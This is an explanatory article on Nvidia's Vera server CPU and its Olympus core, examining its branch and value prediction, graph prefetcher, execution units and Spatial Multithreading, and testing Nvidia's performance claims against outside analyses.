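# Nvidia's Vera CPU and Olympus Core: Design, Measured Performance and Use in Designing Nvidia's Next Chips

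## What did Nvidia announce, and what is Vera?

Vera is Nvidia's central processing unit (CPU) for servers, the computers that fill data centers. Nvidia earns most of its money from graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. Vera has 88 cores, each of which executes instructions independently, and all use a design Nvidia calls Olympus. The chip runs programs compiled for Arm processors, while AMD and Intel, Nvidia's main rivals in server CPUs, make x86 processors. Nvidia pairs Vera with its Rubin GPUs and also sells it for servers without GPUs.

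In July 2026 Nvidia made two disclosures about Vera, five days apart. On 21 July it published a white paper on the design. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera CPU Architecture* reproduces the text, and Tom's Hardware covered the paper the same day. Most of the paper describes the core stage by stage, then the on-chip network, memory, links to other chips and security features. Nvidia claims that the Olympus core completes 1.5 times as many instructions per clock cycle as the core in Grace, its previous server CPU, and up to 1.9 times as many as an x86 competitor. An appendix gives estimated results on SPEC CPU 2026, a standard set of test programs, for one Vera machine and one AMD machine, with the memory and compiler settings of both.

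ServeTheHome's *Diving Deeper on NVIDIA’s Vera CPU* pointed out that Nvidia did not disclose the size of the reorder buffer, which limits how far ahead a core can look for work, or of the register files, which hold intermediate results. Nvidia's paper also adds no detail on how the branch predictor works and gives no clock rate or price. Cozma and Lam (2026) critique all 45 pages in *NVIDIA’s Vera Whitepaper Has a Thread Loose*. They think highly of the hardware but poorly of Nvidia's comparison with x86.

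The chip-design announcement followed on the evening of 26 July, during the Design Automation Conference in Long Beach, California. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia is putting its Vera CPUs to work alongside AI agents* (2026) confirms the date. Nvidia said in a blog post that it is deploying Vera to run the electronic design automation (EDA) software its engineers use to design the company's next CPUs and GPUs. It reported up to 1.5 times the performance on selected workloads for each of two programs that check a design for errors before manufacturing, Cadence's Jasper and Synopsys's VCS.

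Nvidia did not name the machine it compared Vera with, the chip designs it tested or how long any run took. For VCS, it said the test used the same number of cores. SiliconANGLE left out Nvidia's "up to" when it reported the figure of 1.5 times, so a best case reads like a typical one.

### The work of a CPU beside a GPU

A GPU is good at doing the same arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once, which is most of the work of running an AI model. The CPU does nearly everything else, including running the operating system, moving data to and from the GPU, and executing ordinary programs, whose steps often have to happen one after another.

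Ordinary programs matter more now that AI systems work as agents, which use tools as well as produce text. When a model needs to compile code or query a database, a CPU does the work, and the model has to wait for the result before its next step. Reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model improves by trying things and receiving a score, creates similar work. In Nvidia's example, a model learning to write software generates code on GPUs, clusters of CPUs build, run and test the code, and the results go back into training. A single core often runs one such test from beginning to end. Training runs on a schedule, so a test that finishes too late cannot influence the next step, and the computing used for it is wasted.

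Nvidia's case for fast individual cores is that extra cores don't help an agent that is waiting for one program to finish. Nvidia argued at the Hot Chips conference that server designs have moved toward many weaker cores because cloud companies rent out cores, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera CPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

Nvidia also appeals to Amdahl's law, the formula for the overall gain when only part of a task gets faster. If a fraction *f* of the original time speeds up by a factor *s* and the rest stays the same, then

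speedup = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

In an invented example, an agent step takes 10 seconds, with 8 on the GPU followed by 2 on the CPU. If a new GPU does its part four times as fast (*f* = 0.8 and *s* = 4), the step takes 4 seconds, making it 2.5 times as fast. The CPU's share of the time rises from a fifth to a half, though the CPU has not changed. Replacing the CPU with one 1.5 times as fast then cuts its 2 seconds to 1.33 and makes the whole step 1.2 times as fast. Faster GPUs do make the CPU more important, as Nvidia argues, but by the same formula, an agent's user will notice only part of a CPU's gain.

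### Clock rate, IPC and instruction sets

A core works in time with a clock signal. At 3 gigahertz (GHz) the clock ticks three billion times a second, and each tick is one cycle. The average number of instructions that a core completes in a cycle is its IPC, for instructions per cycle. The time a program takes on one core follows directly:

time = instructions ÷ (IPC × clock rate)

A program of 12 billion instructions takes one second on a core that averages 4 instructions per cycle (IPC) at 3 GHz, or on one that averages 2.4 at 5 GHz. Nvidia says it designed Olympus for high IPC because high clock rates use more power and are hard to sustain when every core is busy.

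The number of instructions in a program depends on the instruction set, the basic operations that a processor can execute. A program compiled for x86 has to be recompiled to run directly on an Arm chip, and the new version will usually have a different instruction count. For example, a single x86 instruction can fetch a number from memory and add it to another, while Arm code needs two instructions, a load and an add.

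IPC alone is therefore not enough to rank chips with different instruction sets. Suppose a program takes 10 billion instructions on x86 and 12 billion on Arm. At equal clock rates, an Arm core with 1.2 times the IPC of an x86 core would finish at the same time. Nvidia's figure of 1.5 times the IPC of Grace is easier to interpret, because both chips run Arm code. Converting its figure of 1.9 times the IPC of x86 into a difference in running time would require instruction counts and clock rates, and the white paper's text gives neither. Cozma and Lam note that Nvidia did not let outside testers monitor the clock rate in May. The SPEC appendix is more useful for this comparison because its scores are based on the time whole programs take to run, which already reflects instruction count, IPC and clock rate.

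A cache is a small, fast memory on the processor that holds recently used data and instructions, because fetching them from main memory can take hundreds of cycles. Vera has three levels of cache. Each Olympus core has a 64 KB first-level cache for instructions, a 96 KB first-level cache for data, and a 2 MB second-level (L2) cache that it can reach in about 10 cycles. All 88 cores share a 164 MB third-level (L3) cache.

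A hardware thread is a stream of instructions that a core keeps ready to run. Each Olympus core can hold two, so the operating system counts 176 processors. Two threads on one core share its circuits, so they do less work than two cores would. Nvidia calls its method of sharing the circuits Spatial Multithreading.

### From Denver to Olympus

Nvidia has been designing CPU cores for well over a decade. In January 2011, Nvidia (2011) announced Project Denver, a plan for high-performance Arm cores in products from personal computers and servers to supercomputers, with the CPU on the same chip as the GPU. Denver reached the market in 2014 in the Tegra K1, a two-core chip used in Google's Nexus 9 tablet. Its design was unusual in that a layer of software below the operating system translated frequently used Arm code into an internal format, which the core then ran in order. Olympus is far more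 conventional, as ServeTheHome observes, and follows the same broad plan as other current high-end cores.

A second version of Denver followed in 2016, and a successor named Carmel in 2018. WikiChip describes Carmel as a custom 64-bit Arm core designed by Nvidia. The Jetson AGX Xavier, a module for embedded devices, has eight Carmel cores, and Nvidia lists their clock rate as 2,265 MHz. Neither the June 2026 datasheet for Vera nor the text of the white paper gives a clock rate.

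None of these cores powered a mainstream server, despite Nvidia's ambitions in 2011. When Nvidia entered that market with Grace, it licensed a finished core from Arm, the Neoverse V2. This was the cautious choice, but ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Vera CPU in Detail* notes that other companies could license the same core, so Grace's cores offered little that a competitor's could not. By designing Olympus itself, Nvidia could fit the core to AI work and pay Arm lower royalties, because a license for the instruction set costs less than one for a complete core. Nvidia also had to build and check the entire core, which is part of the work it now wants Vera to speed up.

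Nvidia designed the Denver and Carmel cores before Olympus, so Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia deep dives Vera CPU for AI data centers* is wrong to call Vera the company's first CPU with a core created in-house. Nvidia more narrowly, and correctly, calls Olympus its "first fully custom data center CPU core".

The table compares Vera with Grace, using ServeTheHome's figures; the Vera column agrees with the datasheet from Nvidia.

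| | Grace | Vera |
|---|---|---|
| Core design | Arm Neoverse V2 | Nvidia Olympus |
| Cores | 72 | 88 |
| Hardware threads | 72 | 176 |
| L2 cache per core | 1 MB | 2 MB |
| Shared L3 cache | 114 MB | 164 MB |
| Memory bandwidth | up to 512 GB/s | up to 1.2 TB/s |
| Memory capacity | up to 480 GB | up to 1.5 TB |
| Power | 250 W | 250–450 W, configurable |

The number of cores rose by only 22%, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between memory and the chip, more than doubled. Bandwidth per core rose from about 7 GB/s to almost 14 GB/s. The AMD chip in Nvidia's SPEC comparison, the EPYC 9755, has 128 cores, so Nvidia clearly chose to make each core stronger rather than add more cores.

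Vera's power range covers only the processor, and Nvidia says a full set of memory draws another 30 to 40 watts. ServeTheHome does not specify whether Grace's 250 watts include memory, so the row's figures can't be used to calculate how much more power Vera draws.

### From first mention to sale

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, first named Vera in a speech in Taipei before the Computex trade show, as Caulfield reported in *‘Accelerate Everything,’ NVIDIA CEO Says Ahead of COMPUTEX*. King and Savov (2024) date the speech to 2 June 2024, so accounts that date the first mention to 2025 are wrong. Huang gave the count of 88 custom cores in 2025, at Nvidia's GTC conference. Nvidia formally launched the chip at GTC on 16 March 2026 (Nvidia, 2026).

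The first outside measurements came in May, when the hardware site Phoronix spent one day testing a pre-production system on workloads that Nvidia had approved. Nvidia published the white paper and the chip-design post in July, and its engineers presented the chip at Hot Chips in August. On 17 November, Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia claims Vera CPU can gain up to 39% performance boost* that Nvidia expects gains of up to 39% from tuning software for Olympus. He added that older code already runs fast on the chip without such changes.

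Nvidia sells Vera in several forms. The best known is the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that combines 36 Vera CPUs with 72 Rubin GPUs. A direct link called NVLink-C2C joins each CPU to its GPUs at up to 1.8 TB/s, and the CPUs and GPUs can use each other's memory. A smaller system, the HGX Rubin NVL8, connects Vera CPUs to Rubin GPUs through PCIe, the industry standard for attaching devices to a processor. Nvidia also uses Vera in a storage processor, the BlueField-4 STX.

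The remaining forms put Nvidia in direct competition with AMD and Intel. The Vera CPU Rack holds 256 liquid-cooled Vera chips, or 22,528 cores, and customers can install it alongside racks of GPUs. Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro offer Vera in standalone servers, and Nvidia promised the first systems for the fall of 2026. These servers take one or two Vera chips, with air or liquid cooling. A two-chip machine has 176 cores and up to 3 TB of memory. Nvidia used a two-chip machine for its SPEC results in July, but it was Nvidia's own reference system, which customers could not yet buy.

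## How does the Olympus core do more work in each clock cycle?

A core can raise its IPC by increasing the number of instructions it can handle in each cycle, or by wasting less of that capacity. Olympus can pass up to ten operations per cycle from its front end to its execution stages. The limit is eight for the Neoverse V2, the core in Grace, and ten for Arm's newer Neoverse V3, according to *Arm Neoverse scheduling models have a way to large decode bandwidth*, a bug report in which the developer camel-cdr compiled figures from Arm's guides.

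Olympus's width of ten is only 25% more than Grace's eight, but Nvidia claims 50% more IPC than Grace in its white paper and "up to 50%" more in a separate blog post. The extra width can't account for all of the claimed gain. If the 50% figure is right, the share of slots that Olympus fills must be about 1.2 times Grace's share, since 1.5 ÷ 1.25 = 1.2.

A short loop makes it easier to see where slots go to waste. Suppose a program adds up elements of a table B in the order that a second table, A, lists them: total = total + B[A[i]]. Programs that work with graphs do this often. On an Arm chip, each pass through the loop can take five instructions:

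1. Load A[i] and move on to the next position in A.
2. Use the number from A to load an element of B.
3. Add the element to the total.
4. Compare the position in A with the end of the table.
5. Branch back to the start if any elements remain.

According to Nvidia's *Olympus CPU Core Software Optimization Guide* (2025), the front end fetches these instructions and decodes them into internal operations. The core then renames each operation's registers and dispatches the operation to its out-of-order part. There, the operation can start as soon as its inputs arrive, even if earlier operations are still waiting.

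### Predicting branches

At the end of each pass, the branch either goes back to the start of the loop or lets the program continue. The core can't determine which until it executes the branch, several cycles after fetching it. Waiting would leave the front end idle, so the core predicts the outcome and keeps fetching. If the prediction is wrong, the core discards everything it fetched after the branch and resumes fetching from the correct instruction.

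Wide cores lose more performance to branch mispredictions. Suppose one instruction in five is a branch, the core predicts 98% of branches correctly and each misprediction wastes 10 cycles. The core then mispredicts once every 250 instructions. A core that would otherwise average 5 IPC takes 50 cycles to run those instructions, plus 10 for the misprediction, so its IPC falls to 4.2. Raising the accuracy to 99% raises its IPC to 4.5, a gain of 9%. The same improvement in accuracy raises IPC by only 5% in a core that would otherwise average 2.5.

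Nvidia calls its branch predictor "neural" and "novel" but does not explain how it works. The best-known neural design is the perceptron, which bases its prediction on a weighted sum. Let *x*₁ to *x*ₙ stand for the outcomes of the last *n* branches, with +1 for a branch that jumped (a "taken" branch) and −1 for one that did not. The predictor calculates

*y* = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

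and predicts that the branch will jump if *y* is zero or more. After the branch executes, the predictor raises each weight whose *x* matched the outcome and lowers the others, unless it was already right by a wide margin. For example, if a branch nearly always does the opposite of the branch before it, *w*₁ becomes strongly negative and the other weights stay near zero. A perceptron can use a long history cheaply because each additional past branch needs only one more weight. A table with an entry for every possible history would double in size each time.

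Cozma and Lam trace this use of a perceptron to AMD's Piledriver core of 2012, and AMD used one again in its first Zen core. In Zen 2, AMD kept the perceptron for a quick first prediction and added a second predictor, called TAGE, that could override it. TAGE keeps tables for branch histories of different lengths and uses the longest matching history. It cut mispredictions by 30%. Cozma and Lam think AMD had probably dropped the perceptron entirely by Zen 5.

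According to the white paper's text on GamesBeat, Olympus uses its neural predictor for branches that conventional history-based methods handle poorly, and it has other predictors as well. Nvidia may well be combining the two approaches, as academic designs have done since the 2010s, so AMD's change of course doesn't mean that Nvidia chose badly. Outsiders can't easily judge how accurate the combination is. Nvidia offers ratios of hardware-counter readings as evidence for its design, but Cozma and Lam object that it never defines them.

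### Fetching from two places at once

The core also needs the target address of a taken branch before it can fetch from there, so it keeps the addresses of recent targets in a branch target buffer. *perf vendor events arm64* (Wicaksono, 2026), a patch that lets Linux users read the core's hardware counters, includes events for transfers between two levels of branch target buffer. It also includes events for a separate predictor that handles branches with many possible targets. Interpreters for languages such as Python rely on these branches to jump to a different routine for each kind of operation.

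Nvidia claims that Olympus can sustain two taken branches per cycle "with zero penalties", meaning that it loses no cycles when its predictions are correct. The loop has a taken branch every five instructions, so a front end that can follow only one per cycle delivers at most five instructions per cycle, half of what the decoder can accept. A front end that can follow two can deliver two passes through the loop, or ten instructions.

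Wicaksono's patch supports Nvidia's claim. It describes a small "L0" instruction cache, between the 64 KB first-level cache and the rest of the front end, that can supply two predicted blocks of instructions each cycle. The white paper's section on the front end doesn't mention this cache.

The fetch width is less clear. ServeTheHome, working from the white paper, gives it as up to 16 instructions of 64 bits each, or 128 bytes per cycle. But instructions in Arm's 64-bit instruction set are 32 bits long, so 16 of them fill only 64 bytes, and 128 bytes would hold 32 instructions.

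The core may read 64 bytes for each of two predicted blocks and keep at most 16 instructions from the total, which would fit the numbers. Alternatively, it may store each instruction with extra information, prepared in advance to speed up decoding, which would take more than 32 bits. Wicaksono's patch has an event for errors in this "predecode" step, so Olympus does have one, but Nvidia has not confirmed either explanation. Which one is right matters little for speed, because even 16 instructions per cycle is more than the decoder can take.

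### Decoding ten instructions per cycle

Fetched instructions wait in a queue with room for 48, enough to supply the decoder for almost five cycles if fetching stalls. ServeTheHome reports that up to ten "fused" instructions can leave the queue in each cycle. Fusing means treating two neighboring instructions as one, typically a comparison and the branch that depends on it, like steps 4 and 5 of the loop. If Olympus fuses that pair, each pass through the loop takes four slots instead of five.

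Ten-wide decoding is no longer unusual among high-end Arm cores. Neoverse V3 also decodes ten instructions per cycle, and HotHardware's *NVIDIA Vera CPU Performance Claims And Olympus Core Architecture Revealed* puts the width of Olympus's front end in the same range as that of Apple's M5-class cores. The contrast is larger with x86, whose instructions can be anywhere from 1 to 15 bytes long. An x86 decoder has to work out where each instruction begins before it can decode several at once. An Arm decoder avoids this problem because Arm instructions have a fixed length.

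Tom's Hardware compares the ten decoders in Olympus with the eight in Zen 5, the core in the AMD chip that Nvidia used for its SPEC comparison. xpu.pub's *Nvidia Vera’s High-Bandwidth Architecture Targets the Agentic-AI Era* (2026) points out that the gap is wider for a single thread, because a thread on Zen 5 can use only four of the eight.

AMD makes up for this with a cache of about 6,000 decoded operations. When a program repeats code, Zen 5 can skip the decoders and take the operations from this cache at up to six instructions per cycle for each thread. In the short loop above, the four-decoder limit would hardly matter. xpu.pub argues that compilers and similar software, which jump around in a lot of code, could often miss the cache and fall back on the four decoders. That is plausible, but xpu.pub doesn't measure how often this happens.

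A reader of Tom's Hardware noticed that Nvidia's diagram of Olympus has no cache of decoded operations, and added that Arm removed such caches from its own recent cores after dropping support for 32-bit programs. Without this cache, Olympus decodes a loop's instructions again on every pass. This uses some energy but saves the space the cache would take up, and programs too large for such a cache lose nothing.

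Some mixes of instructions can't use all ten slots. Nvidia's guide lists per-cycle limits of eight loads and stores, six vector operations and three conditional branches whose direction varies. Two passes of the loop have four loads and two branches, so they fit within these limits. When two threads share the core, the limit falls to four for loads and stores and five for vector operations, but stays at three for branches.

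### Renaming and reordering

Arm programs can name 31 general-purpose registers, the small storage slots that instructions work on, and every pass through the loop uses the same few. Without renaming, the second pass would have to wait for the first to finish with a register before loading its own element of B into it. Olympus avoids this wait by giving each new result its own physical register, of which it has many more than programs can name. It can rename up to ten operations per cycle, so renaming keeps pace with decoding, and the core can work on many passes at once.

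Renaming doesn't help when one instruction really needs another's result. In the loop, each addition needs the previous total. An addition takes one cycle, so the loop can complete at most one pass, or five instructions, per cycle, even though the core has room for ten. A compiler can get around this by keeping two totals and adding them at the end. Many programs have longer chains of dependent instructions that no compiler can split, and a wider core does little to speed them up.

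The reorder buffer tracks every operation in progress so that the core can commit results in program order. When an element of B has to come from main memory, the core continues with later passes until the buffer is full, then stops.

Nvidia calls the buffer large but does not give its size, or the sizes of the register files and the buffers for pending loads and stores. The clock rate is also missing, though xpu.pub speculates that Vera runs at about 3.6 GHz.

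LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler project, models Olympus with a 320-entry reorder buffer and a 10-cycle penalty for a mispredicted branch, but neither figure is evidence about Olympus. The contributor Ricardo Jesus (2025), in *[AArch64] Initial Olympus scheduling model*, took what he could from Nvidia's optimization guide and copied the missing values, including these two, from the model for Neoverse V2, the core in Grace.

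For example, a buffer of 320 entries would hold 64 passes of the loop. At ten operations per cycle, it would fill in 32 cycles, while a wait for main memory can last hundreds of cycles.

Outside testers can measure the buffer's real size once they have a Vera server. They write a program with two loads that both have to go to main memory, then add more and more do-nothing instructions between them. The two waits overlap as long as both loads fit in the buffer. When the second load no longer fits, the running time jumps, and the number of instructions between the loads is approximately the buffer's size.

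### Getting results early

Olympus has several ways to shorten chains of dependent instructions, the simplest of which is move elimination. When a program copies a value from one register to another, the core can point both register names at the same physical register, so the copy needs no execution unit. Intel has done this since its Ivy Bridge chips of 2012.

Memory renaming does something similar for values that pass through memory. Programs often store a value and load it again soon after, for example when one function saves a register before calling another. Even if the value is in the first-level cache, the load takes 4 cycles. If Olympus can tell or predict that a load will return what an earlier store wrote, it passes the value straight to the instructions that need it and checks afterwards. ServeTheHome notes that recent AMD cores do this too.

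With value prediction, the core guesses an instruction's result before the instruction finishes. This is harder than predicting which of two directions a branch will take, because all 64 bits of a value must be right. It can still work because many values repeat or change in a regular way. For example, a program may load the address of the same table thousands of times, or follow a list whose items are evenly spaced in memory.

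Suppose a program has three loads, and the second and third each use the previous load's result as their address. Without prediction, the loads have to run one after another. If the core correctly predicts the results of the first two, all three can start together, and the core checks its predictions when the real values arrive. If the first prediction is wrong, the core detects the error when the first load finishes, and then has to recover and run the other two loads in order.

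The table shows the total time in cycles. The 4-cycle load comes from Nvidia's guide. The 300 cycles for main memory and the 10 cycles for recovery are assumptions.

| Where the data is | No prediction | Both guesses right | First guess wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-level cache, 4 cycles per load | 12 | 4 | 22 |
| Main memory, 300 cycles per load | 900 | 300 | 910 |

When the data is in the first-level cache, a correct prediction saves 8 cycles and a wrong one adds 10, so predictions must be correct more than 56% of the time to improve performance. For main memory, the break-even point is below 2%. The true thresholds are probably higher, because recovering from a wrong prediction can also discard later work that didn't depend on it. The gain in the second row also depends on the reorder buffer being large enough to hold all three loads at once.

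Olympus's value prediction is arguably more unusual than its branch predictor. Cozma and Lam call it one of the core's more unique additions, although researchers had already found value prediction in Apple's cores. AMD's first two Zen generations used it much more narrowly, to predict the results of some floating-point instructions. Cozma and Lam judge from Nvidia's description that the Olympus version is broad and closer to Apple's. Security researchers have shown that attackers can exploit value prediction to leak data on Apple chips, but no one has published comparable findings on whether Olympus is vulnerable.

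### Counting the execution units

Once an operation has its inputs, it goes to an execution pipe, which can accept one new operation per cycle. These are some of the timings in Nvidia's guide:

| Operation | Cycles until the result | Maximum per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Integer addition | 1 | 8 |
| Integer multiplication | 2 | 2 |
| 64-bit integer division | 5 to 20 | 2 |
| Load from the first-level cache | 4 | 4 |
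| Floating-point addition | 2 | 6 |

The maximum for division applies only to starting one, because a division blocks later ones until it finishes.

Nvidia's white paper lists eight simple arithmetic units, two complex ones, four branch units, six vector units, four load pipelines and two store pipelines, for a total of 26 pipes. But ServeTheHome counts 18 in the same paper.

Part of the difference is double counting. The guide lists eight integer pipes for Olympus, two of which also handle longer operations such as multiplication. The two complex units are therefore among the eight, which reduces the total to 24. ServeTheHome also places the four branch units on the integer pipes, which reduces it to 20, and describes two of the four load pipes as shared with stores, which reduces it to 18.

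Nvidia's guide contradicts the last two steps because it lists dedicated branch and store pipes. xpu.pub noticed the conflict between Nvidia's documents and warned that sharing pipes would make the core slower. The guide is version 0.7, from August 2025, and the white paper came out almost a year later, but Nvidia has not said which is correct.

Sharing pipes between loads and stores would matter most to programs that move a lot of data. Adding two tables to produce a third takes two loads and one store per element. The core could process two elements per cycle with four load pipes and two separate store pipes, but only 1.33 with four pipes for everything. Sharing would also affect how Olympus compares with the C1-Ultra, a recent Arm core for consumer devices that xpu.pub considers similar. The C1-Ultra has four pipes that can each do either a load or a store. Olympus has more capacity than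 the C1-Ultra if its store pipes are separate, but less flexibility if they are shared.

Whichever count is right, Olympus has far more pipes than the ten operations it can dispatch per cycle. The extra pipes are useful because programs don't use all types of pipe evenly. Several additions waiting for the same load may become ready in the same cycle, and the core can then run them together.

Each of the six vector units applies one instruction to several numbers at once. The units are 128 bits wide, enough for four 32-bit numbers, so Olympus can process up to 24 such numbers per cycle. Grace's core has four units of the same width and can process 16. Olympus's units also support FP8, an 8-bit number format common in AI, and two of them can run encryption instructions.

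AMD's Zen 5 has four 512-bit vector pipes, two of which can only add, according to xpu.pub. The other two can multiply thirty-two 32-bit numbers per cycle, more than Olympus can. This design suits long, regular calculations on tables of numbers. Olympus's six narrower units are better when a program has many separate floating-point operations that it can't pack into wide vectors.

### Fetching data before the program asks

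The second load in the loop is the hardest for the core to speed up. The elements of A lie next to each other in memory, so an ordinary prefetcher can detect the pattern and request them early. The elements the loop reads from B may be scattered, and the core can't compute the address of B[A[i]] until it has the value of A[i]. Olympus has what Nvidia calls a graph prefetcher for this case. Nvidia calls the load from A the producer and the load from B the consumer.

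Suppose that B starts at address 1000, that each element takes 8 bytes and that A begins with 7, 2 and 9. The prefetcher could then work as follows:

1. The program loads 7 from A and then reads B at address 1056. On the next pass, it loads 2 and reads address 1016.
2. The prefetcher works out how the values relate to the addresses. The values differ by 5 and the addresses by 40, so the address is 1000 plus 8 times the value.
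3. While the program is still on an early pass, the core fetches a later part of A, including A[60], which holds 53.
4. The prefetcher calculates 1000 + 8 × 53 = 1424 and requests the data at that address.
5. When the program reaches A[60], the element of B is already in the cache.

Nvidia confirms that the hardware learns the relationship and then issues consumer requests ahead of the program, but it has not explained how the learning works or how far ahead the prefetcher can run. If a pass takes 5 cycles and a main memory access takes 300, the prefetcher has to stay 60 passes ahead to hide the whole wait.

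Out-of-order execution provides some of this benefit, because the core can start the loads for later passes while an earlier one waits. But the reorder buffer has to hold all the instructions in between, which limits how far ahead those loads can be. A prefetcher doesn't have this limit, so it helps most when each pass contains many other instructions.

Nvidia also promotes the graph prefetcher for "pointer-heavy" code, a wider claim than its explanation supports. The white paper describes a prefetcher for array indirection, the pattern in B[A[i]], where the core can read far ahead in A because it reads A in order. In a linked list, each item holds the address of the next, so the core has no such array to read ahead in. Value prediction may help if the addresses follow a pattern.

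Cozma and Lam show that Intel has a similar prefetcher, although ServeTheHome wrote that, to its author's knowledge, neither Intel nor AMD had one. Intel has shipped a data-dependent prefetcher since at least 2022, and its Granite Rapids server chips have an "array of pointers" prefetcher that reads ahead in a table and fetches whatever its entries point to. Cozma and Lam regard this as fundamentally the same idea as Nvidia's, though they describe Intel's version as fairly constrained. Nvidia's version should work on more programs because it handles B[A[i]], where the table entries are positions that the prefetcher has to convert into addresses. In Intel's description, the entries are already addresses.

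Prefetching data that the program doesn't need uses up memory bandwidth and can push useful data out of the cache. Olympus can adjust how aggressively it prefetches, and Wicaksono's patch has counters for four modes, from most aggressive to most conservative. The patch also lists about a dozen prefetch engines, mostly by abbreviation. None has "graph" in its name, although one called SIP_CONS may be the consumer half of the graph prefetcher. For each engine, the counters record how many lines of data it brought into the L2 cache and how many of those the program used. If Nvidia said which engine is the graph prefetcher, anyone with a Vera server could measure how much it contributes.

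## How do two threads share one Olympus core?

A core with many execution pipes often leaves most of them empty. Its program may be waiting for main memory, or its instructions may depend on each other so closely that only a few can run at once. Simultaneous multithreading (SMT) fills some of the empty pipes by letting the core run a second stream of instructions at the same time.

Sharing a core works well for the loop that adds up elements of table B. Because each addition has to wait for the previous total, one thread fills only five of the core's ten slots. A second thread running the same loop on different data keeps its own total, so it can use the other five. As long as the data is in the cache, the two threads together do twice the work of one thread running alone.

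Most pairs of programs don't fit together this well. If two threads could each fill seven slots on their own, they would need 14 together. The core has ten, so at least one thread has to slow down.

Nvidia's example is a sandbox, the closed environment where an agent runs code. In the white paper's text on GamesBeat, the sandbox has one main thread and many small jobs, such as timers, logging and network traffic. A second hardware thread can do these jobs on the same core, so they interrupt the main thread less often.

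### How ordinary SMT works

An SMT core shares different stages in different ways. Cozma and Lam explain that the fetch, decode and allocation stages typically serve one thread per cycle. Thread A's instructions might enter in one cycle and thread B's in the next. If B has nothing to fetch, A can use B's turn.

The execution and memory stages typically treat operations from both threads the same way. Renaming has already given every result its own physical register, so the threads can't overwrite each other's values. An addition from thread A and a load from thread B can start in the same cycle.

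Buffers need more care because operations can stay in them for a long time. If A is waiting for main memory, its later operations could fill the reorder buffer and leave no room for B. x86 designers have long prevented this by dividing some buffers between the threads. Intel's first processors with Hyper-Threading (its name for SMT), released in 2002, let each thread use at most 63 of the reorder buffer's 126 entries when both were active. They also split the load and store buffers in half.

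A single thread on Olympus can use all ten of the core's decoders, whereas AMD's Zen 5 keeps its decoders split between two threads even when only one is running. According to a Tom's Hardware reader, Zen 5 also caps how much of certain shared structures one thread can take, and relaxes more of its limits when the other thread is idle.

### What Nvidia divides

Nvidia argues that ordinary SMT makes performance unpredictable. One busy thread can slow the other by competing for decoders, pipes and cache. Engineers call this the noisy neighbor problem, and some operators turn SMT off to avoid it. An Nvidia marketing page recommends Vera to these operators (Nvidia, 2026).

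Nvidia's Spatial Multithreading divides the core's resources between the two threads. Nvidia says one thread can run at high speed while the other handles background work, or the two can run separate jobs with less interference.

According to Nvidia's optimization guide, when both threads are active, each gets roughly half the core's normal throughput for most instructions. For example, the maximum number of integer additions one thread can perform per cycle falls from eight to four, and the maximum number of loads falls from four to two. The limit on operations dispatched per cycle falls from ten to five. Nvidia doesn't say whether the limit of five is per thread, but it almost certainly is, since otherwise the core would do less work with two threads than with one.

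The execution pipes are easy to divide because Olympus has an even number of each type. ServeTheHome calls this pairing an important part of how Spatial Multithreading works. It also explains an exception in the guide for some instructions, whose rate doesn't fall when the second thread starts. These instructions, such as those that check whether a program's pointers are authentic, can use only one particular pipe and run at one per cycle. Nvidia dedicates that pipe "per-thread", which presumably means each thread gets its own pipe from a pair.

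A few of the dispatch limits don't halve when two threads are running. Each thread can still dispatch up to five vector operations per cycle, so the two could dispatch ten together. The core has six vector pipes, so at least four operations would have to wait.

Nvidia seems to expect most customers to run one main job per core. In March, it advertised that its Vera CPU Rack could hold more than 22,500 sandboxes. That is one sandbox per core, which leaves the second thread for supporting work.

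### The dispute over the diagram

A diagram in the white paper contrasts Spatial Multithreading with "Traditional SMT (x86)", which it shows as two threads taking turns at every stage, including branch prediction, decoding, execution and memory access. Cozma and Lam call this the paper's first major technical error. The description is fair for fetching and decoding on many cores, but wrong for execution and memory access, where operations from both threads run in the same cycle.

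Nvidia made a worse mistake in its March blog post, where it blamed traditional SMT for "frequent context switching between threads". In a context switch, the operating system saves one task's registers and loads another's. SMT reduces the need for this because the core holds the registers of both threads at once.

Andrea Righi (2026), an Nvidia engineer who works on the Linux kernel, drew the same distinction in an email to other kernel developers on 3 July. He explained that two tasks run concurrently on a core's two threads but need context switches on a single hardware thread. The white paper came out less than three weeks later with the misleading diagram, and Tom's Hardware repeated the claim that traditional SMT "time-slices execution".

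The white paper's text is more accurate than its diagram. The text describes traditional SMT as two threads sharing the same resources and interfering with each other, which does happen.

Cozma and Lam also insist that Spatial Multithreading is still SMT. They are right, since the core runs two instruction streams at the same time, and Nvidia abbreviates the name to SMT. Partitioning isn't new either, as the Intel and AMD examples show. But Nvidia may divide more of the core than its rivals do, which could noticeably reduce how much one thread interferes with the other.

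### Fixed halves or free sharing

Suppose a unit has eight identical pipes, and thread A has six operations ready in a certain cycle. How many of them can start depends on thread B and on how the unit shares its pipes. The table compares three methods:

- **Fixed halves:** each thread has four pipes and can't use the others.
- **Free sharing:** the unit chooses operations in proportion to how many each thread has ready.
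- **Halves with borrowing:** each thread has four pipes, but can also use any that the other leaves empty.

| B's ready operations | Fixed halves | Free sharing | Halves with borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A runs 4, total 4 | A runs 6, total 6 | A runs 6, total 6 |
| 2 | A runs 4, total 6 | A runs 6, total 8 | A runs 6, total 8 |
| 6 | A runs 4, total 8 | A runs 4, total 8 | A runs 4, total 8 |
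| 10 | A runs 4, total 8 | A runs 3, total 8 | A runs 4, total 8 |

With fixed halves, A runs four operations whatever B does, so an operator can predict how long A's job will take. But the core leaves pipes idle when a thread is waiting. In the first row, B is waiting and A still can't use more than half of the unit.

Free sharing gets at least as much total work done as fixed halves in every row, but A's rate varies from three to six operations. Borrowing gets the same total as free sharing and keeps A's rate at four or more. A's speed still depends on B, but B can't slow A below its speed with fixed halves.

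It matters a great deal whether an Olympus thread can borrow idle resources, but Nvidia hasn't said. Tom's Hardware raised the question in July. In August, ServeTheHome reported from Hot Chips that the design is "statically partitioned", which suggests that each thread gets a fixed half of the resources. Nvidia's own wording leaves room for some sharing. The white paper contrasts Vera with designs "relying primarily on opportunistic time-sharing", and in a blog post Nvidia changed "primarily" to "solely".

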